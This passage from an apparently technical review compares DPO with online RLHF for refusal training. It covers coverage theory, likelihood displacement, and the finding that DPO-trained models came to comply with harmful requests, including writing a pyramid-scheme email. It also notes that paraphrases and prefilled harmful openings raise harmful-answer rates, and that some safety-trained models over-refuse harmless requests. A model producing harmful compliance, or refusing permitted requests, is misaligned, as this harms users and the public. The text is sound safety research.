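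A very low probability $p$ of a harmful answer to one wording of a request offers little assurance about other wordings. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28 percent for the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 samples per request, replacing the original wording with the worst paraphrase raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

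Estimates for many prompts can help predict the highest tail probability among new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluated prompts whose tail probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts from the same source exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict results for 70 percent of their paraphrases from the other 30 percent, and the predictions were close. Because the split was random, paraphrases of the same request would fall on both sides, which made the test easier than predicting responses to entirely new requests.

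Testing with realistic conversations has the same limits. Eshra and colleagues cite OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use, and note that its estimates become imprecise once the behaviour is rare enough. By the rule of three, a simulation of 100,000 conversations with no harmful answers would only put the overall rate below about 3 in 100,000. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 30 harmful answers daily.

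## What fixed response pairs leave undetermined

Sampling a finished model can show how much probability it gives to harmful answers, but not which part of its training is responsible. One possible cause is the preference dataset, because the DPO loss does not directly constrain responses outside the dataset's pairs. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about what can happen to those responses. Most of the theorems favour online training, but they rely on assumptions that matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare.

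### Two refusals and one harmful answer

Xu and colleagues use an example with only three possible responses. Two can stand for differently worded refusals, A and B, and the third for a harmful answer. The reference policy gives each refusal half the time and never gives the harmful answer. The dataset contains a single pair, in which refusal A is preferred to refusal B.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities for refusal A and refusal B. Because the reference policy gives both the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to

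$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. The harmful answer does not appear in the loss.

| Policy | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

PPO cannot reach the policy in the last row. The RLHF optimum only rescales the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability at the optimum.

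The example is half of a proof that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. It shows that DPO has solutions PPO lacks, and the other half shows that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. If a reward model fits the pairs as well as possible, its training loss is at the minimum. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective for that reward model has a DPO loss equal to this training loss, because DPO is derived by rewriting the reward in terms of its optimal policy. Any policy that PPO can find therefore also minimises the DPO loss, even if it exploits a mistake in the reward model.

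### How much depends on the zeros

The table contains zeros that a real model would not produce. Refusal B drops to exactly zero because it lost the only comparison in the data. If people preferred refusal A four times in five, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss would be lowest when refusal A was four times as likely as refusal B. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, under Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy that minimises the loss assigns nonzero probability to every response in the data that the reference policy could produce.

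This does not remove the problem, because the loss still determines only the ratio between the probabilities of the two refusals, not their total. Refusal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which leave nothing for other responses, have the same loss as 0.08 and 0.02, which leave 0.9. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes such solutions as a line of equally good policies that extends to a point where both responses in the pair have almost no probability.

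Real datasets also tend to have only one label per pair, so every comparison looks unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that when no response appears in more than one pair, some of DPO's optimal policies put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. The constant $\beta$ can slow training's approach to such a policy but cannot change the final policy.

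The reference policy's zero probability for the harmful answer matters more, because nothing else keeps PPO away from the bad solution. Suppose the reference policy instead gives the harmful answer once in a million times. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO would give that answer with probability 0.9 if the reward model scored it about 1.5 points above refusal A. The data don't rule out such a score, because the single pair contains no information about the harmful answer. For a real model, the advantage of online training in this example therefore depends on whether the reward model gives sensible scores to harmful answers that were not in its comparison data.

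### Whether training finds the bad solutions

Xu and colleagues prove that a bad DPO solution exists, but gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, may not find it. In the simplest version of their example, gradient descent makes the harmful answer rarer. The model has a separate adjustable logit for each of three responses, and it starts with a probability of 0.4995 for each of two refusals and 0.001 for the harmful answer. Each training step raises the logit of refusal A, lowers that of refusal B by the same amount and leaves that of the harmful answer unchanged. By the time refusal A is 100 times as likely as refusal B, the probability of the harmful answer has fallen from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000.

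Other starting points and models can give the opposite result. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using pairs that included only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave absent responses scores that were too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applied to them.

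Song and colleagues ran two artificial experiments that differ in whether the model can generalise from one response to another. In the first, 16 numbers described each of 100 responses, and the model had to base its preferences on those numbers. The data contained 10,000 comparisons among 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the best response more likely, even while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In the second experiment, 500 responses shared no features, so comparisons among half of them gave the model no information about the other half. DPO raised the average probability of the responses missing from the comparisons, both good and bad.

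Language models resemble the first experiment more than the second, since harmful answers to the same request have much in common. Real networks would provide the best evidence of where the probability goes. In a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO raised the probability of the model's most likely response, which was neither a preferred nor a rejected response in the data. In a safety-trained model, the most likely response to a harmful request is normally a refusal, so this effect could even help. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports a shift towards responses outside the data, which must happen whenever both responses in a pair lose probability.

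### Global and local coverage

The examples so far have had a handful of responses. To get a general result, Song and colleagues use coverage, which measures how large the ratio of a policy's probabilities to those of the data can become. They assume that the reference policy generated the response pairs, so its probabilities stand in for those of the data. Global coverage requires a single limit that holds for every possible policy $\pi$:

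$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

The limit must hold even for a policy that always gives the same response, whichever response that is. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is therefore at least one divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. If the reference policy gives some response zero probability, no finite limit exists.

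Softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability, so a language model always has global coverage in the formal sense, but the constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible sequences of 200 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so at least one sequence has a probability no higher than $10^{-1000}$, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{1000}$. A guarantee that multiplies an error by this number is too loose to be useful in practice.

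Local coverage asks for less. It requires a limit on the ratio only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is at most some value $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$$

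The set of policies this close to the reference policy is called a KL ball. Since the ball contains only some of the possible policies, $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and can be much smaller. An algorithm that provably stays inside the ball can rely on the smaller constant.

### Why DPO can leave the ball

The reward that a DPO-trained policy implies is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, Z(x)}$$

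Song and colleagues assume that training succeeds, in the sense that this implied reward is close to the true reward $r^*$ on responses drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$$

This credits DPO with more than it can learn from comparisons, which reveal only differences between rewards, not their absolute level. The average weights each error by how often the reference policy gives the response, so an error on a response the policy never gives doesn't affect the average, however large it is.

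Their counterexample again has three responses, of which the reference policy gives only two. Let the implied reward of both covered responses be too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$, which just satisfies the assumption. Each then has a probability of $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$ times its ideal value. The ideal values add up to one, so the third response gets what is left:

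$$1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward error of only 0.01, the leftover probability on the third response is 9.5 percent. Because the reference policy assigns that response zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO has no guarantee on that objective without global coverage.

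The infinite penalty disappears once the reference policy gives the third response some probability, but the trained policy can still give that response 9.5 percent of the time. Suppose that both covered responses are refusals with a true reward of 0, and that the third is a harmful answer with a true reward of −1 and a reference probability of one in a million. The ideal policy would give the harmful answer about once in 22 billion samples. A policy that gives it 9.5 percent of the time implies a reward of about 1.15, which is more than two points too high. Weighted by the response's reference probability, this error adds less than 5 percent to the average squared error. A model can therefore pass a strict accuracy test on typical responses while being badly wrong about a rare harmful one.

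### Why online training stays inside it

In online RLHF, if the model starts to give a response that the reference policy almost never gives, and that response is sampled during training, its log ratio is large and the KL penalty pushes its probability back down. DPO applies no such penalty to responses outside its training pairs.

Song and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by assuming that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, so this is realistic. For the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective, the log ratio of any response to the reference policy is

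$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The first term is at most $R'/\beta$. The constant $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so $\log Z(x)$ cannot be lower than $-R'/\beta$. Together these give

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy therefore stays in a ball of known size. If $J$ stands for the RLHF objective with the true reward, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ for the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy, the two guarantees are

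$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) \le O\left(C_{\mathrm{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\right)$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}) \le O\left(C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}} = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The left-hand sides are regrets, which measure how far each policy falls short of the best one. The $O$ notation omits constant factors. With equally accurate rewards, the regret bound for online RLHF is never larger than the bound for DPO and can be much smaller.

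### What the guarantee leaves open for rare answers

A bounded reward can still be wrong about harm. Suppose that, for the same three responses, the reward model correctly scores both refusals 0 but scores the harmful answer +1 instead of −1. Its average squared error is only 4 in a million, because the reference policy gives the harmful answer so rarely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the harmful answer 2.2 percent of the time, about 20,000 times as often as the reference policy does. The solution's reverse KL is about 0.2, and the limit $2R'/\beta$ is 20.

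As this shows, a small reverse KL does not prevent large ratios on rare responses. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio for a response can be as large as

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)$$

which grows explosively as $\pi(y \mid x)$ gets smaller. A response that makes up a thousandth of the model's output contributes only a thousandth of its log ratio to the reverse KL. If training raised a harmful answer from one in a billion to one in 1,000, a millionfold increase, the reverse KL would rise by only about 0.013. For the exact solution with $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the log ratio does put a ceiling on every response's gain, but the ceiling is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

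The regret bounds have a similar limitation, because they concern average reward. If a harmful answer scores one point less than a refusal, giving it once in 1,000 times lowers the average by only 0.001. A regret bound would therefore have to be around one in a million to guarantee a tail probability below one in a million. Even with a coverage constant of 1, that requires a squared reward error of about $10^{-12}$. In the standard analysis that Song and colleagues cite, this error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so the guarantee would need something like a trillion of them. Actual models may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the bound is no reason to expect that they will.

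The argument so far assumes an online algorithm that solves its objective exactly. PPO estimates the objective from samples, so its KL penalty acts directly on an uncovered harmful answer only if that answer is sampled. In the three-response example, where the harmful answer has probability 0.9, this would happen quickly. The argument for online training is therefore strongest when offline training makes an uncovered harmful answer common, and much weaker when both methods leave a harmful answer at one in 100,000. Xu and colleagues found higher average safety rates for PPO than for DPO in experiments with SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, but an average rate cannot distinguish between these two cases.

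### Adding fresh samples to DPO

If DPO falls short because it doesn't control the reverse KL, adding that control should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on fixed pairs with a reverse KL penalty on newly sampled responses. The penalty makes these responses less likely in proportion to how much more probable they have become than under the reference policy. HyPO needs no reward model because it doesn't have to judge the new responses.

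They trained two sizes of Pythia, an openly available model family, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each trained model, and the results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

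HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. When both methods trained for five passes over the data instead of one, DPO also drifted further from that policy. On a general chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Generating fresh samples made HyPO slower, and its chat run took 18 hours instead of 3.

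These results support the claim that DPO drifts because it does not measure its own drift. They also show that the control on drift was loose, since a reverse KL of 49 means the trained model's summaries were typically about $10^{21}$ times as likely under that model as under the reference policy. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain everything that makes online RLHF work.

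Neither experiment measured harmful answers, and Song and colleagues say that the method may not address toxic behaviour. The KL term does not depend on whether an answer is harmful. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, HyPO's penalty discourages the trained model from giving it more often but does nothing to make it rarer, so any reduction has to come from the fixed pairs.

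### A rival explanation of the online advantage

Three of the five researchers behind *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) had also worked on the coverage theory, but came to doubt that it was the main explanation. The paper starts from the puzzle that online training should have nothing extra to learn from, because the reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses and samples from the model being trained contain no new human judgements.

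On-policy reinforcement learning and offline preference optimization provably give the same solution if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies can imply and the optimization is exact. This holds however good or bad the coverage is. The result is consistent with Xu and colleagues, whose example relies on a reference policy that gives a response zero probability, and with Song and colleagues, who limit the reward model's scores but not the rewards that DPO implies. Any difference must therefore come from such restrictions or from how real networks learn.

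Swamy and colleagues then compared the approaches on TL;DR summaries with as few other differences as possible. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same starting model, human preferences and settings. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a learned reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became the new pair. The online version had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with a smaller preference dataset.

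They accept that poor control of the reverse KL contributes to the gap, but give several reasons why it cannot be the whole cause:

- HyPO adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO and still does not match full online methods.
- SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy at all, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on tasks where staying close to the reference policy is of little use.
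- Their own online and offline runs had the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the coverage account also predicts that fresh pairs will help. Fresh pairs come from the current model, so they include responses that the original pairs missed.

Their own explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy directly. Online training first finds a simple reward model and then searches only the policies that are best under it, whereas DPO searches all policies. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did.

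If online training does better because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, a round of online DPO raised the offline model's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other case, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words match a human-written one in the same order. A reward model can reproduce those scores only by learning what the human summaries say, which would be enough to write them. Online training did not improve the model here, although a second pass of offline DPO improved it slightly.

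Coverage could also explain the result for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer possible responses and the pairs cover a larger share of them. It explains the ROUGE-L result less well, since changing the scoring formula does not shorten the summaries. The ROUGE-L experiment is the best evidence that something besides coverage affects the results.

How this would carry over to refusals is uncertain. A refusal is easy to write, and most of the difficulty is in recognising that a request is harmful, which both the policy and the reward model must do. The theory of Swamy and colleagues might therefore predict that online training has little advantage on plainly harmful requests and a larger one on requests that need a careful partial answer. They tested only summaries and measured which ones a judge preferred on average, so neither prediction has evidence yet.

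### Coverage that improves during training

In iterative DPO, coverage can change from round to round, whereas Song and colleagues treat it as fixed by the reference policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a simple version in which an oracle labels each new batch of pairs. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the ideal policy than the old one. Its samples then cover the ideal policy better, which makes the next batch more informative. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

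To get an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the model's parameters, they find that offline DPO needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons in the worst case, while the iterative version needs about

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the starting model's responses cover the ideal policy, and $R$ limits how far apart the two can be. If $C$ is one million, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 100 million comparisons offline and about 4 million online, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Neither method avoids the first factor of $C$, because both start by sampling from the same model.

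The result holds under these conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the oracle labels each pair according to the true preferences. With a biased oracle, the model converges to the oracle's preferences instead.
- The policy is a linear softmax model, in which a fixed list of features describes every response and training adjusts only the weight of each feature.
- Some setting of those weights gives exactly the ideal policy.
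- Each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with $C$.
- Responses from the ideal policy vary in every feature.

Under these conditions, the result constrains the probabilities of rare answers more tightly than the regret bounds do. In a linear softmax model, small errors in the weights cause only small relative errors in the probability of every response, however rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every response's probability would be within about 22 percent of its ideal value, even for harmful answers that the model had never sampled. This works because the features carry everything learned about one response over to all the others, which is not assured in a real network.

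The condition on variation is hard to meet in refusal training. Suppose one feature separates harmful answers from refusals, and the ideal policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times. If the feature does not vary on other prompts, its variance under the ideal policy is also about one in a million. The batch size that Kim and colleagues require is inversely proportional to the smallest such variance, so each round would need millions of samples, multiplied by $C$. Better coverage of the ideal policy also does not provide more harmful answers to learn from, since the ideal policy almost always refuses.

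To get around poor coverage, Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that its responses vary as much as possible in every feature. In their linear setting, two rounds are enough, and the number of samples needed no longer depends on $C$ or on how much the ideal policy's responses vary. For refusals, such a distribution would have to include harmful answers that the model almost never gives, much as a developer might add them by hand to an offline dataset.

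## Where the probability goes when DPO lowers a rejected answer

Coverage theory explains why DPO can move probability onto responses outside its pairs, but it does not predict which responses gain. In refusal training, harmful completions can gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two models trained with DPO to refuse harmful requests complied more often after training. The paper attributes this to likelihood displacement, a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training.

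### How both responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose training makes the preferred response 10 times less likely and the rejected response 1,000 times less likely. The gap between their log probabilities grows by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred response became 100 times more likely and the rejected one's probability didn't change.

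Other responses gain whatever probability the pair loses, but this amount is tiny for a long response. A particular 50-token refusal might have a probability of one in a billion, so the model could lose it entirely without any visible effect. Damage occurs when lowering one refusal's probability also lowers that of others with similar wording, until refusals as a group lose a noticeable share of the total.

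Spreading also explains how the preferred response's probability can fall. If every response had its own logit, as in the three-response example with gradient descent, each DPO step on a pair would raise the preferred response's probability. But in a neural network, all responses depend on the same weights, so the part of the update that lowers the rejected response can also lower a similar preferred response, by more than the other part raises it.

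Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, as when probability shifts from one wording of a refusal to another. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, as when probability shifts from refusals to harmful completions.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In the paper's simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues gave the model a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers, each a single token. They repeated this for up to ten prompts, each asking the model whether it would say a certain statement about ends justifying means.

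Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this drop was benign because other spellings of "yes" became more likely instead.

The reversal in OLMo-1B was temporary. After 5 steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, nearly all the gain had gone to "no" with a leading space, and at step 100 it was split between "no" and "No", again with a leading space. Without the initial fine-tuning, the same pair produced no catastrophic shift in this model. DPO can therefore pass through a bad state before reaching a good one, which is a concern mainly when training is short.

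The cause lies in how a model calculates logits. After reading the text so far, the network produces a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding $W$, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them number by number and add up the results. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, from the rejected token towards the preferred one. Any other token $z$ gains or loses according to

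$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

Suppose each unembedding is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is 1 − 2 = −1. A step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. "No" rises relative to "Never", which is what DPO trains for, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which directly raises the logit of "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger.

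Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the measurements fit this account. In Gemma-2B, the direction from "Never" to "No" has a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Nearly all of the movement therefore does nothing to make "No" itself more likely.

### Refusal training that increased compliance

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used 85 percent of them, about 370, for training. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the requests. Their procedure had four steps:

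1. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, by plain sampling at temperature 1.
2. The benchmark's judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as preferred.
3. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose between them.
4. The model trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, in a single pass.

Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. They fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. One example in the paper is a request for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused twice before training but wrote the email afterwards.

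Over 70 percent of the pairs consisted of two refusals, so most of the training resembled the "No" and "Never" experiment. The tie-breaking reward model had picked one refusal as better, and DPO lowered the probability of the other. The average log probability of the preferred refusals also fell, by 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma, making a typical preferred refusal more than $10^{20}$ times less likely.

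Razin and colleagues describe this data as on-policy because the model wrote its own responses. But the responses all came from the initial model and stayed fixed, so the training was offline. As compliance rose, the training algorithm received no new samples that reflected it. Self-generated data alone did not prevent the failure, although in other safety experiments self-generated pairs produced the safest DPO models.

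Razin and colleagues probably made the fall larger by using the highest learning rate that still lowered the training loss and by training only on harmful requests. The run was short, at about 12 updates of 32 pairs each. Longer training might have restored some refusals, since the "Yes" answers in OLMo-1B disappeared with more steps.

### Similarity and the CHES score

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues extended their analysis from single tokens to whole responses. They found that the preferred response tends to fall when its hidden embeddings resemble those of the rejected response. From this they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

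$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the rejected response's sum points strongly in the same direction as the preferred response's sum. Computing the score requires only one run of the model over the dataset, with no training.

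The score also simplifies the exact analysis, in which each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. It sets all these coefficients to one because most are positive (over 69 percent on average in the models and datasets tested).

The score nevertheless predicted displacement well on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Razin and colleagues ranked its pairs by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

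Longer rejected responses tend to have higher scores, because their sums contain more terms and nearly all the products are positive. For the safety data, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals generally scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

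The CHES ranking may not stay accurate throughout training. *REAL* (2024) found that embeddings of responses alone changed little during DPO, which would let trainers choose pairs before training, but that embeddings of prompt and response together changed noticeably. CHES uses embeddings that depend on the prompt, so trainers might need to recalculate its scores during a long run.

### Three remedies compared

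Razin and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the fall in refusals: keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, adding a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, and replacing the pairs with "gold" ones from the benchmark. In each gold pair, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was not. A range of other models had written these responses, and people had labelled them.

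| Training data and loss | Change in log probability of preferred responses, Gemma-2B-IT | The same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with the supervised term |

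Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. This displacement was benign because probability moved from the refusals in the data to other refusals. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a poor guide to safety unless someone also checks which responses become more likely.

The filter kept only about 18 pairs. Results were similar when it kept up to 15 percent of the data, or about 55 pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. Most low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one non-refusal, so a trainer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs of that kind. Both filters work only if the model still complies fairly often when sampled.

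The gold pairs avoid that requirement because the non-refusals come from other models. Pairs written by other models also did better here than unfiltered pairs written by the model itself, which reverses the usual ranking. The gold runs used a learning rate five times lower, so the data source may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a clear contrast between the two responses can matter more than which model wrote them.

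Razin and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and measured refusal rates on a few hundred prompts at temperature 0.7. These rates are too coarse to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers. If one of the remedies had raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 1,000 on every prompt, the refusal rates would have looked the same. The large fall in refusals with unfiltered pairs is good evidence that DPO can move probability to harmful answers, but the results with the remedies show only that refusals did not fall on average.

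### When displacement does not make a model less safe

Razin and colleagues do not claim that the failure is universal, and they note that developers have used DPO and similar methods successfully. More recent experiments show both displacement and better safety scores. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned base models from eight families to follow instructions and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. They tracked probabilities in one model, Gemma-2, and preferred responses became much less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels to swap or discard pairs with an unsafe preferred response. Across the models, both methods were still among the best at resisting four sets of harmful requests.

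But models trained with DPO and SafeDPO also refused more harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, and the quality of their ordinary answers fell. Probability may have moved from careful, safe answers to blunt refusals. That would be the reverse of what happened to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where training lowered the probability of refusals.

Pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer have a different weakness, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace to the gradient of the DPO loss. Let $g$ be how much the log probability of the refusal has gained on that of the harmful answer since training began. DPO raises the refusal with a strength proportional to

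$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}}$$

At the start, $g$ is zero and the strength is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength falls below 0.01 once $g$ reaches 50. Making each token of a 500-token harmful answer about 10 percent less likely can raise $g$ that far. DPO can therefore nearly stop training on a pair without making the refusal any more likely.

### Changing the loss

Zhao and colleagues respond by splitting the loss in two. One part raises the probability of the refusal with constant strength, however rare the harmful answer has become. The other lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. They get the harmful answers from a copy of the model that they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, so the method does not depend on the safe model producing any.

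Zhao and colleagues also insert the first few tokens of a harmful answer after the prompt and train the model to refuse from there. This matters for rare harmful answers because sampling sometimes produces a compliant opening by chance. If the model then returns to a refusal nine times in ten, the probability of a harmful answer is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. They report large reductions in successful jailbreaks, especially those that supply the start of a harmful answer, but jailbreak success doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers to plain requests.

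Cherednichenko and Klypa keep the comparison between the two responses and add a penalty on each response's drift from the reference model:

$$\log \cosh\left( \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

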